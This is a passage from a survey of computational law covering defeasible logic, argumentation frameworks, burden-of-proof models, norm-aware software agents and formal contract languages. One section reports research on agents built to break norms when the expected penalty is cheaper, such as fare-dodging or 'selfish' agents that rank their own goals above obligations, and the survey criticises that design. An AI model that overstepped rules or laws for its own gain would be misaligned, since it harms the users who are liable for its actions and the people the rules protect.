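- **r2**, a town bylaw of 2019: a trader who pays the fee does not get a licence to sell alcohol within 100 metres of a school.
- **r3**, a national statute of 2014: a farmer who sells her own produce gets a licence.

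Classical logic fits these rules badly. If Nora has paid, r1 implies that she gets a licence. When the clerk learns about the brandy and the school, r2 implies that she doesn't, but the first conclusion still stands. In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so every other applicant would get a licence too. The encoder can't solve this by deleting a rule, because all three are valid law.

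The encoder could write the exceptions into r1, as the nationality program did with negation as failure. But then a new statute may require changes to the code for rules that the legislature did not amend. *How Argumentation Theory Can Be Used in Automating Reasoning about Conflicts*, by a practitioner who encodes legislation, recommends keeping one section of code for each section of law. An exception in rule 3 then requires no change to the code for rule 1.

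### Defeasible logic

In 1987 Donald Nute, John Pollock and Ronald Loui each published a system for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. Nute's became known as defeasible logic. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, describe its five ingredients, which are enough to encode Nora's case:

```
facts         pays_fee, brandy, near_school, own_produce

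strict rule   s1:  brandy → alcohol

defeasible    r1:  pays_fee ⇒ licence
rules         r2:  pays_fee, alcohol, near_school ⇒ not licence
              r3:  own_produce ⇒ licence

defeater      d1:  complaint ~> not licence

priorities    r2 > r1,  r3 > r2
```

A strict rule has no exceptions. A defeasible rule gives its conclusion unless contrary evidence defeats it. A defeater can only block a conclusion. For example, a pending complaint against a trader blocks the conclusion that she should get a licence, but it doesn't support the conclusion that she should be refused one.

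A conclusion is defeasibly provable if it follows from the facts and strict rules alone. Otherwise it must pass three tests:

1. Some strict or defeasible rule supports it, and all the conditions of that rule are provable.
2. The opposite conclusion does not follow from the facts and strict rules alone.
3. Every rule or defeater for the opposite conclusion either has a condition that provably fails or loses to a stronger rule on this side whose conditions are provable.

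The derivation for Nora runs as follows:

```
1. alcohol                           from brandy, by s1
2. r1 and r3 support "licence"       she has paid; the brandy is her own produce
3. nothing strict proves "not licence"
4. r2 supports "not licence"         but r3 > r2
5. d1 does not apply                 nobody has complained
6. licence                           from 2 to 5
```

If the clerk knows only that Nora has paid, the conclusion is "licence". When the clerk also learns about the brandy and the school, it becomes "not licence". When the clerk then learns that the brandy is Nora's own produce, it becomes "licence" again. Without priorities, the second and third sets of facts would prove neither conclusion.

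Rules supporting a conclusion can together defeat the opposing rules, even if none defeats them all. In an example by Antoniou and colleagues, a platypus has fur and is a monotreme, which suggests that it is a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, which suggests that it isn't. Each reason against "mammal" loses to a different reason for it, so the platypus is a mammal. Circular rules are a bigger problem. If the town required a permit to get a licence and a licence to get a permit, the logic could neither prove that Nora gets a licence nor show that this can't be proved.

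The method is fast. Michael Maher showed in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* that its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the encoding. A program called Deimos could handle hundreds of thousands of defeasible rules. "Propositional" means the rules contain no variables, so a rule about any trader must be copied for each trader. In a town of 1,000, a rule that relates three people would need a billion copies. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) presents a variant for large collections of rules that is also linear in the propositional case, but exponential once variables are allowed.

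The priorities in Nora's case come from three old legal principles. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, list them:

| Principle | Which rule wins | In Nora's case |
|---|---|---|
| *lex specialis* | the more specific | r2 over r1 |
| *lex posterior* | the more recent | r2 over r1, and r2 over r3 |
| *lex superior* | the one from the higher authority | r3 over r2 |

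The principles disagree about r2 and r3. The encoding above silently assumes that rank matters more than date.

### Dung's graphs of arguments

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, builds on the proverb that whoever has the last word laughs best. His framework contains no rules, only a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which.

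Suppose the town discovers that a neighbour grew half of Nora's apples. There are now five arguments:

- **A:** Nora gets a licence because she paid the fee.
- **B:** Nora gets no licence because she sells alcohol near a school.
- **C:** Nora gets a licence because the brandy is her own produce.
- **D:** The brandy is not her own produce because a neighbour grew half the apples.
- **E:** The brandy is her own produce because she distilled all of it.

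B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. Suppose first that a court has already held that distilling counts for more than growing. Then E attacks D, but D does not attack E.

To find the *grounded* set, start with nothing and keep adding every argument whose attackers all come under attack from the set so far:

```
step 1    E             nothing attacks E
step 2    E, C          E attacks D, the only attacker of C
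step 3    E, C, A       C attacks B, the only attacker of A
step 4    no change
```

Nora gets her licence. A comes back in, although B attacks it, because C disposes of B.

Without the court's decision, D and E attack each other. Every argument then has an attacker, so the first step adds nothing. The grounded set is therefore empty, and a cautious clerk would draw no conclusion.

Dung also defined less cautious sets. A set is admissible if its members don't attack each other and the set attacks every argument that attacks a member. A *preferred* set is an admissible set that is not part of a larger admissible set. Nora's dispute has two, {A, C, E} and {B, D}, which are the positions her lawyer and the town's lawyer would defend. A *stable* set contains no internal attacks and attacks every argument outside it. Both of Nora's preferred sets are also stable.

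Some disputes have no stable set. Suppose three town bylaws fix the hour at which Nora's stall must close. Brandy stalls close at six (2005), stalls near a school at eight (2010), and drinks stalls at ten (2015). A later bylaw beats an earlier one unless the earlier one is more specific. The 2010 bylaw therefore beats the 2005 one, and the 2015 bylaw beats the 2010 one. But the 2005 bylaw beats the 2015 one, since every brandy stall is a drinks stall. The three arguments attack each other in a circle, so the only preferred set is empty and no stable set exists. Many researchers thought that a missing stable set must be a sign of a bug. Dung disagreed, and here the bug, if there is one, is in the bylaws. (Defeasible logic normally excludes circular priorities from the start.)

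The grounded set is easy to compute, because each step before the last adds at least one argument. Deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred set is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time. Five arguments have 32 subsets to check, and fifty have about 10¹⁵.

Dung proved that several existing logics for reasoning with exceptions, and logic programming with negation as failure, are special cases of his framework. But Modgil and Prakken point out that the framework includes no guidance on how to define the arguments and attacks. Someone who draws Nora's graph by hand can easily leave out an attack.

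### Arguments built from rules

Prakken and Sartor filled this gap in *A Dialectical Model of Assessing Conflicting Arguments in Legal Reasoning* (1996) and a related paper of 1997. In their system an argument is a chain of rules, and two arguments conflict if they lead to opposite conclusions. Priorities decide which of them wins. The encoder doesn't have to fix the priorities beforehand, because the system can derive them from further rules:

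```
p1:  x is later than y ⇒ x > y                lex posterior
p2:  x has a higher rank than y ⇒ x > y       lex superior
p3:  ⇒ p2 > p1                                rank matters more than date
```

A proof takes the form of a debate. Nora opens with r3. The town answers with r2 and adds that r2 is five years newer (p1). Nora replies that a national statute outranks a bylaw (p2) and that rank matters more than age (p3). The town has no rule left to cite. An argument is justified if its proponent can leave the opponent without a move, whatever the opponent tries. The town's best hope would be a rule that supports the opposite of p3, and the debate would then move to whether rank or age matters more.

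Lawyers can argue over which of two conflicting rules prevails. *The Pleadings Game* (Gordon, 1993) describes a hypothetical case in which Smith and Jones have both lent Miller money for an oil tanker, and Miller repays neither. Smith claims that his right to the ship is effective under the Uniform Commercial Code, which is state law. Jones answers that the federal Ship Mortgage Act requires Smith to have filed a document. Smith replies that the Code is newer, and Jones says that federal law takes precedence even over newer state law. The possible issues Gordon lists for the court include which of these principles prevails, whether a ship counts as "goods", and whether Smith had filed the document.

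ASPIC+, which grew out of a European research project, generalizes this approach. It builds arguments from strict and defeasible rules and distinguishes three kinds of attack:

- *Undermining* attacks a premise. D undermines C by denying that the brandy is Nora's own produce.
- *Rebutting* attacks a conclusion. B and C rebut each other, and the priority of r3 lets only C's attack succeed.
- *Undercutting* attacks the step from premise to conclusion. The town might point to a clause that exempts markets on town land from the 2014 statute. This would stop r3 without giving any reason to refuse a licence.

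The successful attacks form a graph, and Dung's definitions then pick out the winning arguments.

The result also depends on which rules the system compares. Suppose Nora relies on a ministry guideline, which ranks below a bylaw, to show that distilled apples are "produce". If an argument is only as strong as its weakest rule, hers loses to r2. But Prakken and Sartor observe that lawyers usually compare only the rules that directly conflict. Here those are r2 and the statute, so Nora wins. ASPIC+ supports both methods, and whoever encodes the rules has to choose.

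### Who has to prove it?

Without a court decision on distilling, Nora's dispute has two preferred sets and an empty grounded set, but a town clerk still has to send her an answer. Law usually resolves such a draw with the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is balanced.

Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, built rules for assigning the burden of proof into a program. Carneades has three kinds of premise: ordinary premises, assumptions and exceptions. Whoever puts forward an argument must always support its ordinary premises. Assumptions hold until somebody questions them. The other side must produce evidence for an exception.

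Each statement also has a proof standard. An argument counts as defensible if all its premises hold, and the standards are:

- **Scintilla of evidence:** at least one defensible argument supports the statement.
- **Best argument:** some defensible argument for it has priority over all the defensible arguments against it.
- **Dialectical validity:** at least one defensible argument supports it, and there is none against it.

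Under the second standard, with D and E equally strong, whether Nora gets a licence for her brandy depends on how the statute is worded, even though the facts and arguments stay the same. If "own produce" is an ordinary premise of r3, she has failed to prove it, so r3 does not apply, r2 beats r1, and she gets no licence. If the statute instead covers everything a farmer sells, with an exception for produce that isn't her own, the town has failed to prove the exception and she gets the licence.

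Defeasible logic also refuses her the licence if D and E are equally strong, although it has no notion of a burden of proof. Neither "own produce" nor its opposite is provable, so r3 does not apply and r2 wins. With Dung's grounded set, nothing is decided. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta defended this second kind of result. They held that an argument that ends in a draw is a "zombie", which is not accepted itself but can still prevent others from being accepted. Gordon and colleagues replied that there is no real draw once one side has the burden of proof, because that side has lost the point. Their reply is convincing for a clerk who must decide by a deadline. But a logic that always counts a draw against whoever needs the premise will be wrong wherever the law puts the burden on the other side.

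In criminal law, a defendant who claims self-defence has to produce some evidence of it (the burden of production), and then the prosecution has to persuade the jury that it wasn't self-defence (the burden of persuasion). Gordon and colleagues modelled a Californian murder trial in which one witness says that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife, and another says that the defendant had time to run away. If neither testimony is stronger, the claim of self-defence stands and the murder charge fails. In a civil case about the same killing, where the defendant has both burdens, the claim would fail. They compare this to the case of O. J. Simpson, who was acquitted in criminal court but lost the later civil case.

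They do not claim that any of their standards adequately represents a legal one, and they left "beyond a reasonable doubt" for future research. Kathleen Freeman and Arthur Farley had proposed a definition of that standard in 1996, which requires a "strong" argument that defeats all the other side's rebuttals. An argument's strength depends on the types of rule and inference it uses. Their definition is precise, but a jury's doubt is often about whether a witness is lying.

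### Which premise will the court accept?

Outside research, people have mostly adopted the simpler parts of this work. Some compliance tools use defeasible logic, and the programming language Catala lets users write exceptions separately from the general rule. Several pilot projects for online public debate used Zeno, a predecessor of Carneades. ASPIC+ has seen less practical use, though Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Relating the ANGELIC Methodology to ASPIC+* connects it to a method for building legal applications and provides a program that helps prepare arguments.

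One reason may be that the logics are most helpful where lawyers disagree least. Prakken and Sartor acknowledge that exceptions and hierarchies in legislation usually give a clear result, and that conflicts arise more often from competing interpretations. Any lawyer could quickly rank Nora's three rules, for example, but no proof procedure can answer the difficult question of whether "own produce" refers to growing or to distilling. An encoder who ranks E above D has decided the case, even though the line of code looks like a technical setting.

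Courts may also rely on a premise that nobody has encoded. In a well-known American case, a man who had killed his grandfather claimed his inheritance. He met all the conditions of the statute and no statutory exception applied, but the court rejected his claim on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Jaap Hage and Bart Verheij designed Reason-Based Logic for such cases. It treats principles as reasons for or against a conclusion, and lets a reason count against applying a rule even when the rule's conditions are met. But the conflict stays unresolved unless somebody enters which reasons outweigh which.

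The objection that these systems organize a dispute without predicting its outcome is correct, but organizing it saves work. If the brandy is Nora's own produce, she gets the licence under r3 and nobody needs to measure the distance to the school. If it isn't, the case depends on the distance, because at 101 metres r2 no longer applies and r1 gives her the licence. Gordon designed the Pleadings Game for this purpose. It records what each side has conceded or denied, and ends with a list of the points a court still has to decide.

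## Software agents that reason about norms, from 1993

Gordon's Pleadings Game leaves the disputed points to a court, and most of the other programs described so far produce an answer for somebody else to act on, such as a clerk who sends a letter. A software agent acts by itself, for example by bidding in an auction or planning deliveries, so it can break a rule as well as apply one.

In 1993 Jones and Sergot published a chapter on law and computer systems. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) cites it for the question of why programmers rarely represent norms explicitly. One answer is that a program already models ideal behaviour, so breaking a rule would be a fault, like crashing. That holds for a library program that has no command for lending a sixth book, but not for agents that pursue their own goals, because those goals may conflict with the rules.

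A multi-agent system is a group of interacting software agents. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) define the research field of normative multi-agent systems as the intersection of multi-agent systems and systems of norms.

### Barriers or inspectors

A railway can install barriers that open only for a valid ticket, or it can leave the platform open and send inspectors through the train. Researchers call the first method regimentation, which makes violations impossible, and the second enforcement, which leaves them possible but penalizes them.

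*Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on institutional design, names two drawbacks of regimentation. Regimentation requires somebody to build the barrier or program the agent directly, and it leaves no room for emergencies in which a driver ought to exceed the speed limit. Enforcement avoids both problems but needs further norms to back up the first one. For example, a passenger without a ticket must pay a fine, and if he refuses, the guard should throw him off the train. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues observe in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* that the sequence ends only with a punishment that somebody can force on the violator.

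Electronic institutions rely mainly on regimentation. Researchers in Barcelona developed them in the 1990s, using a fish auction as their model. The designer divides the activity into scenes, such as registration, bidding and payment, and specifies which messages each participant may send in each scene. Anyone's agent can join, but its messages pass through a program called a governor, which forwards only the permitted ones. For example, the governor blocks any bid an agent makes on a crate of fish after the auctioneer has sold it.

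The governor doesn't need information about an agent's goals or how the agent works. But it can only block forbidden messages, not make an agent send a required one. If the winning bidder doesn't pay, the institution can bar him from the next auction as a sanction. The institution also can't verify whether the crate contains the fish the seller described.

### Agents that can disobey

When norms are enforced, the agent has to decide whether to comply. *Deliberate Normative Agents* (Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues, 2000), first presented in 1999, proposed a design for agents that represent norms explicitly and deliberate about them. According to *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2013), the proposal set out the tasks such an agent must perform but gave no concrete mechanism for deciding when to obey.

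The BOID architecture adds obligations to a common agent design known as BDI, in which the program stores its beliefs, desires and intentions (what it has already decided to do) separately. All four components contain if-then rules, and a fixed order determines which component's rules apply first. A later rule can't add anything that contradicts an earlier result.

Four components can be ordered in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues kept the six in which beliefs come first, since an agent that puts desires before beliefs would engage in wishful thinking. In a "social" agent, obligations come before desires, and in a "selfish" one, desires come before obligations. One of their examples, slightly simplified, is about a trip to a conference:

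```
intention     go to the conference
belief        the secretary has booked an expensive flight
obligation    if I go to the conference, I must not spend too much
belief        if I have an expensive flight and must not spend
              too much, I stay in a cheap hotel
desire        not to stay in a cheap hotel
```

The social agent applies the obligation first and concludes that it will stay in a cheap hotel, so it can no longer apply the desire. The selfish agent applies the desire first and stays in the better hotel.

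Criado and colleagues object that the programmer fixes this order in advance and the agent can't change it. A social agent will give up the better hotel whether the overspending would be 10 euros or 10,000. Broersen and colleagues did not attach gains and losses to the rules, but left that idea for later research.

### A piano, a trailer and a fine

*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a programming language that takes sanctions and deadlines into account. An obligation in N-2APL specifies who must do what, by when, and the sanction for failing to do it.

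Suppose a software agent plans the trips of a removal firm's only van. It is noon, and the agent has two tasks:

```
goal          move a piano by 15:00        2.5 hours    earns 100 euros
obligation    return a trailer by 14:00    1 hour       fine of 60 euros
```

The van can't do both in time. If it returns the trailer first, the piano arrives at 15:30, and if it moves the piano first, it is still busy at 14:00.

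N-2APL treats the obligation as another goal, whose priority reflects how important it is to avoid the fine. It goes through the tasks from highest to lowest priority and accepts each one that the van can finish on time without missing the deadline of a task already accepted. The programmer sets the priorities. A selfish agent ranks its own goals above all obligations, and a social agent does the opposite. A third agent might rank tasks by the amount of money at stake. It would move the piano for 100 euros, pay the 60-euro fine and have 40 euros left. If the fine were 150 euros, it would return the trailer instead.

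Now suppose the firm must also clear some rubbish from the pavement by 15:00, which takes an hour, or pay a fine of 70 euros. The van has time for the trailer and the rubbish, or for the piano alone. The table shows what each agent does and how much money the firm ends up with:

| How the agent chooses | Trailer fine 60 | Trailer fine 150 | Trailer fine 60, rubbish fine 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own goals first (selfish) | piano, +40 | piano, −50 | piano, −30 |
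| Obligations first (social) | trailer, 0 | trailer, 0 | trailer and rubbish, 0 |
| Largest single amount first | piano, +40 | trailer, 0 | piano, −30 |
| Best total | piano, +40 | trailer, 0 | trailer and rubbish, 0 |

The agent that ranks tasks by amount makes a mistake in the last column. It accepts the piano because 100 is more than 70 or 60, and never considers that the two fines add up to 130. Alechina and colleagues accepted this limitation deliberately. In N-2APL, one task of higher priority outweighs any number of lower ones, partly because sanctions are often hard to add up. (Their own example is a reviewer who can't say whether missing a deadline for a major conference is as bad as missing two for small workshops.)

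The other reason is computing time, since finding the best total is NP-complete and 40 tasks have about a trillion possible combinations. N-2APL's method takes time proportional to the square of the number of plans. The difference matters for an agent with hundreds of tasks, but the removal firm would do better with an agent that checks every combination.

N-2APL also abandons a task once the agent can no longer meet its deadline, because the agent will incur the sanction anyway. The trailer would therefore stay in the firm's yard, although in law the firm would normally still have to return it. To capture that duty, the programmer must add a contrary-to-duty obligation to return a late trailer, with its own deadline and sanction.

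### When breaking the rule is cheaper

Winikoff and colleagues offer a method that works with existing agent languages. The programmer turns each norm into a choice among three plans: comply, violate, or do nothing because the norm doesn't apply. In their example, an agent takes the train to work. A ticket costs 1, and travelling without one has an expected cost of 1.5, given the chance of getting caught.

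The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects its attitude toward paying for public services. A ticket priced at 1 counts as 0.5 if the factor is 0.5, and the agent buys it, but counts as 2 if the factor is 2, and the agent rides without paying. If driving is cheap enough, the norm can also lead the agent to take the car when it would have taken the train had it ignored both the ticket and the fine.

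Researchers have given reasons for wanting an agent that can break rules, for example by dodging fares. Winikoff and colleagues point to people who broke COVID lockdowns because they felt they had to see their families. Criado and colleagues describe a route planner whose user may want to speed to arrive sooner, and argue that people won't delegate tasks to an agent that doesn't decide as they would. Criado and colleagues also add shame and pride to the agent's calculation, because people obey even norms that carry no penalty.

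The lockdown case is a good argument for allowing exceptions, but the fare-dodging agent breaks the rule without any emergency, because the expected fine is low enough. Criado and colleagues note that the user may be legally liable for what the agent does. Later proposals for law-following AI would not let an agent break the law just because doing so is advantageous.

### Pac-Man and the ghosts

The agents described so far follow plans that a programmer wrote. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so there is no list of plans to check for violations. In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues connected such an agent to a "normative supervisor", which applies a version of defeasible logic with operators for obligation.

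Before each move, the supervisor translates the situation into facts, adds the norms, and uses a theorem prover to work out which actions the norms forbid. The agent then chooses among the remaining actions. If every action breaks some norm, the supervisor recommends those that violate the norms least.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, also used the prover during training. Whenever the agent chose a forbidden action, it received a punishment, which it learned to avoid alongside its ordinary goal of scoring points. The test was a small version of the video game Pac-Man, with a board of 15 squares and one ghost. Pac-Man gets 500 points for winning and loses 500 if the ghost eats him. After eating a special pellet he can eat the ghost for another 200 points, but the norms forbid it indirectly:

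```
Pac-Man must be benevolent
eating a person        counts as    not being benevolent
eating a blue ghost    counts as    eating a person
```

Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games:

| Use of the norms | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 851 | 68.5% | 442 |
| punishment in training | 142 | 82.0% | 434 |
| supervisor during play | 0 | 46.6% | 25 |
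| both | 1 | 86.3% | 448 |

The supervisor alone prevented every violation but ruined the agent's game, because the agent had learned to play without the norms and the supervisor then blocked some of its moves. Neufeld compares this to a car that has to turn back because it learns only at the gate that the road is private. With punishment alone, the agent played well but still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. The agent did best with both, and its only violation was an accident in which Pac-Man ran into the ghost just as he ate the pellet.

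Because the norms are separate from the learned behaviour, they are easy to understand and change. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the ghost and retrained the agents, they again ate 851 ghosts. But the board had only 15 squares, which made the norms very easy to apply.

The method also had trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose a delivery robot must stop at a door and, if it doesn't, must sound a warning as it passes. Passing violates the duty to stop whether or not the robot sounds a warning, so the robot receives the same punishment either way and has no reason to learn to give one.

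Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, adapted another technique to minimize penalties for violations, and showed in case studies that it could handle such duties. If the norms are ranked strictly, however, the agent may ignore all but the most important one. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) therefore relax the ranking, which improved overall performance in Pac-Man. N-2APL's priorities are similarly strict, and led the van's agent to accept 130 euros in fines for a 100-euro job.

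### Who encodes the norms?

The removal firm's agent never has to read a hire contract, because in N-2APL an outside organisation sends each agent its obligations as data, with the deadline and the sanction filled in. The programmer supplies the duration of every plan. Winikoff and colleagues likewise state that their norms are "explicitly given and engineered into the system". The EMIL project built agents that recognize norms by themselves, but according to Criado and colleagues, the first version obeyed every norm it recognized.

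Somebody also had to decide in advance how to classify the situations an agent might meet. The Pac-Man supervisor relies on a function that labels each situation with the facts that hold in it, and on a rule that moving onto a frightened ghost's square counts as eating the ghost. This causes no difficulty in a video game. In a driving example, Neufeld suggests a rule that moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe, but a car that followed it could hardly leave a narrow garage. The removal firm has a similar problem if the driver leaves the trailer outside the hire company's locked gate at 13:50. The agent can't compare plans until somebody decides whether the trailer counts as "returned".

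Language models can avoid some of this work because they can take norms in ordinary language. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts older agents, whose designers agreed on exact rules beforehand, with language-model agents, which follow norms mostly through training and written instructions. One technique, Constitutional AI, gives a model a written list of principles and has it correct its own answers to fit them. Designers no longer have to encode each norm, but they can also no longer use a prover to show which actions the norms forbid.

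*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) likewise presents language models as an alternative to encoding norms by hand. It tests how well they recognize when characters follow or break norms in stories told through text and pictures. The intended application is robots that learn norms from how others interact.

Learning a norm that nobody has stated is harder, as it was for Hart's boy in church. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language-model agent joins a group of agents debating questions. The group follows a hidden norm and shares its reasoning only with members who comply, so the newcomer has to work out the norm to benefit from the debate. The models managed this only with an explicit framework for reasoning about norms. Even then, they copied what the others did without working out whether it was part of the norm, and kept doing so when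 the researchers penalized unnecessary copying.

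## Formal languages for contracts, from 2000

The hire contract contained the duty to return the trailer, but somebody had to extract that duty before the removal firm's agent could receive it as data. The parties to a contract can avoid this step by writing the contract in a formal language. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) points out that modern legal systems let the parties express their agreement in any language they prefer, including a programming language.

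In 1988 Ronald Lee proposed a logic program for electronic contracting that tracked who had to do what and by when. Nick Szabo coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s for an agreement that software or hardware carries out. His example of a primitive ancestor was the vending machine, which takes the coins and releases the drink without the buyer and seller having to trust each other. Banks borrowed more from a design that dealt only with payments than from either Lee's or Szabo's work.

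### An option in a few lines

A bank could write a separate program for every kind of contract it trades. Peyton Jones, Eber and Seward (2000), in *Composing contracts*, instead defined a small set of building blocks, called combinators, from which a programmer can assemble bonds, options and contracts that nobody has named yet. These are some of the blocks, in a simplified notation based on the revised version by Peyton Jones and Eber, *How to write a financial contract*:

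```
zero          no rights and no obligations
one k         receive one unit of currency k immediately
scale n c     contract c with every payment multiplied by n
give c        contract c with the two sides swapped
c and d       both contracts
c or d        one of the two, whichever the holder chooses
when t c      contract c, starting on date t
```

A zero-coupon bond makes a single payment on a fixed date:

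```
bond t n k  =  when t (scale n (one k))
```

One part of an example by Peyton Jones and Eber is to receive 100 dollars on 29 January 2001 and pay 105 dollars on 1 February 2002, which amounts to a loan. The right to decide on 30 June 2000 whether to take this loan is an option:

```
loan    =  bond (29 Jan 2001) 100 USD  and  give (bond (1 Feb 2002) 105 USD)
option  =  when (30 Jun 2000) (loan or zero)
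```

A program can read the schedule of payments from these lines. On 30 June it prompts the holder to choose. If the holder takes the loan, the program collects 100 dollars in January 2001 and pays 105 a year later.

Another program can use the same lines to calculate what the option is worth. It replaces each block with an operation on values: "and" adds, "give" changes the sign, "scale" multiplies, "or" takes the larger value, and "when" averages over the possible futures and discounts the result. Suppose that on 30 June the market interest for the period of the loan will be either 7% or 3%, with equal weight. In dollars of January 2001, the values are:

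| Market interest | Obligation to take the loan | Option |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 100 − 105/1.07 = 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 3% | 100 − 105/1.03 = −1.94 | 0 |
| average | −0.04 | 0.93 |

A bank would use many more possible rates. Two banks may disagree about the rates, and therefore the price, but can still share one description of the contract. According to the forum thread *Could you share the paper "How to write a financial contract"?*, the two papers are the basis of a contracts library from the software company Digital Asset.

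The description doesn't cover what happens if the borrower fails to pay the 105 dollars. The blocks specify payments, and the calculation assumes the parties make them.

### Standards for banks

ACTUS (Algorithmic Contract Types Unified Standards) gives banks predefined contract types rather than components to combine. According to A-Team Insight's *ACTUS Foundation Releases Open Source Standard for Financial Markets Contracts*, the standard combines a dictionary of contract terms with an algorithm for each contract type. The user picks a type and fills in the amount, dates and interest rate, and the algorithm generates the expected payments. Legalese's *actus*, an implementation in the programming language L4, lists about 32 types.

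The types are based on the pattern of payments rather than legal definitions, as BSI's *ISO/NP 26618 Financial Services* explains. A bond and a bank loan that both pay interest each year and return the principal at the end can belong to the same type. This helps a bank add up its risks, but it doesn't help a lawyer who needs to know which creditor gets paid first in a bankruptcy. ACTUS is now a candidate for an international standard, and ISS's *ISO/NP 26618 Financial Services* (2026) records the proposal at an early stage in February 2026.

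The Common Domain Model is an open standard for describing financial products, trades and the events in a trade's life, such as a change in its interest rate. Its best-documented use is reporting trades to regulators. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body for derivatives, noticed that each bank interpreted the reporting rules for itself, with inconsistent results. An industry committee now agrees on one interpretation, and programmers encode it using the model. ISDA (2022) released the first version of this code, for American rules, for free.

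JPMorganChase has implemented the system as a primary means of reporting, according to ISDA's *DRR InfoHub* (2023), and the Ontario Securities Commission is working with ISDA to review the code for Canadian rules. The investment bank Natixis CIB adopted the system in April 2026 (Mondo Visione, *Natixis CIB Adopts ISDA’s Digital Regulatory Reporting Solution*, 2026). The London Stock Exchange Group has built it into a platform that processes trades.

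Firms that ISDA (2025) interviewed said they had better data and high acceptance rates at the repositories that collect trade reports. But ISDA is promoting its own system, and a repository can accept a report that describes a trade wrongly.

A bank can report trades this way without running its contracts as code. ISDA and the company Tokenovate have set up a task force to make that possible. The task force is starting with automatic interest rate updates, according to Finadium's *ISDA to develop smart contract framework for CDM adoption*.

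### Flour, late payment and a rented bicycle

A contract for goods needs more than a schedule of payments, because the parties want to know what they can do if something goes wrong. Symboleo, a language for commercial contracts, therefore has obligations and powers as basic elements. *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts* (2024) describes how a specification first defines the roles, goods and events, then lists the parameters to fill in for each deal, and then states the obligations and powers as if-then rules. Suppose a bakery orders flour from a mill. In simplified form, the rules might be:

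```
delivery    the mill must deliver the flour by 1 March
payment     if the mill delivers,
            the bakery must pay 1,500 euros by 15 March
interest    if the bakery violates "payment",
            it must pay 1,500 euros plus interest
exit        if the mill violates "delivery",
            the bakery has the power to end the contract
```

The interest rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Symboleo avoids Chisholm's paradox by treating a violation as an event that triggers another rule. The exit rule is a power in Hohfeld's sense, so if the mill is late and the bakery does nothing, the contract continues.

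*A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (2025) turns such specifications into programs that can monitor a contract's performance, for example in a supply chain. *Logical foundations of Smart Contracts* (2025) translates them into a logic of actions, in which an action can create an obligation for whoever performs it.

Stipula is closer to an ordinary programming language. Crafa, Laneve and Sartor (2021), in *Pacta sunt servanda*, built it around agreement, permissions, violations and obligations. A Stipula contract moves through states, and each state determines what each party may do. In a bicycle rental, for example, the program holds the payment and gives the customer the lock code. A timed event ends the rental and can impose a penalty if the customer has not returned the bicycle.

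The program can't detect whether the bicycle came back with a bent wheel. The parties can name an authority in the contract to decide such disputes, and the program then divides the money according to the verdict. Leaving classification to people is sensible, but it means the program guarantees only that the payment matches the verdict.

### Why finance went first

Symboleo and Stipula are still mainly research languages, while banks have used formal descriptions of contracts for years. A duty to pay 105 dollars on 1 February requires almost no classification. If the amount depends on an interest rate, both banks can look up the rate in the same published source. Banks also want standard terms, since each may have thousands of trades and both sides of every trade must calculate the same payment.

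Even in finance, an observable event can prove less dependable than it looked. In 2000 a programmer could reasonably assume that somebody would publish LIBOR, the rate at which large banks lent to each other, for as long as any contract needed it. The main dollar version ended in 2023, and many older contracts had no workable substitute, so lawyers and legislators had to supply one.

The flour contract might also require the mill to make "reasonable efforts" to find other flour if the harvest fails. It might let the bakery end the contract only for a "material breach", the term that Layman Allen left to the courts. The parties can replace that term with "delivery more than five days late". But a three-day delay may ruin a bakery that needs the flour for Easter, while a ten-day delay may not matter in a quiet month. Parties often keep the vague term because negotiating every such case would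 cost more than the flour is worth.

Someone encoding a contract can leave "material breach" for a person to decide, as the nationality program did with "good character". A duty of good faith is harder to isolate because it limits how a party may use its other rights. The encoder would have to attach a condition to every power in the contract.

Derivatives contracts contain vague clauses too. ISDA's 2002 standard agreement requires a party that closes out trades after a default to value them using "commercially reasonable procedures". Most trades end without a default, so banks can automate the payments and leave their lawyers to interpret that clause.

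### Looking for contradictions

A formal contract can be tested before anyone signs it. Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues built ContractCheck, a tool for checking agreements to buy a company (*Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts*, 2025). It uses a solver to determine whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together and, if they can't, to identify a small group that conflict.

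In the main example for ContractCheck, Eva sells a pretzel bakery to Chris for 40,000 euros, payable on day 28. A later clause transfers the bakery to a bank as security for a debt. Eva must own the bakery to hand it over, but the bank owns it, so the solver reports a conflict. The contract as a whole can still be carried out, because Chris can pay on day 28, withdraw, and get his money back on day 29. ContractCheck therefore tests each duty separately as well as the whole contract.

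It also found a problem with the deadlines. Eva guarantees that the bakery can make 10,000 pretzels a day:

```
day 28    the sale closes
day 29    Chris complains that the bakery makes too few pretzels
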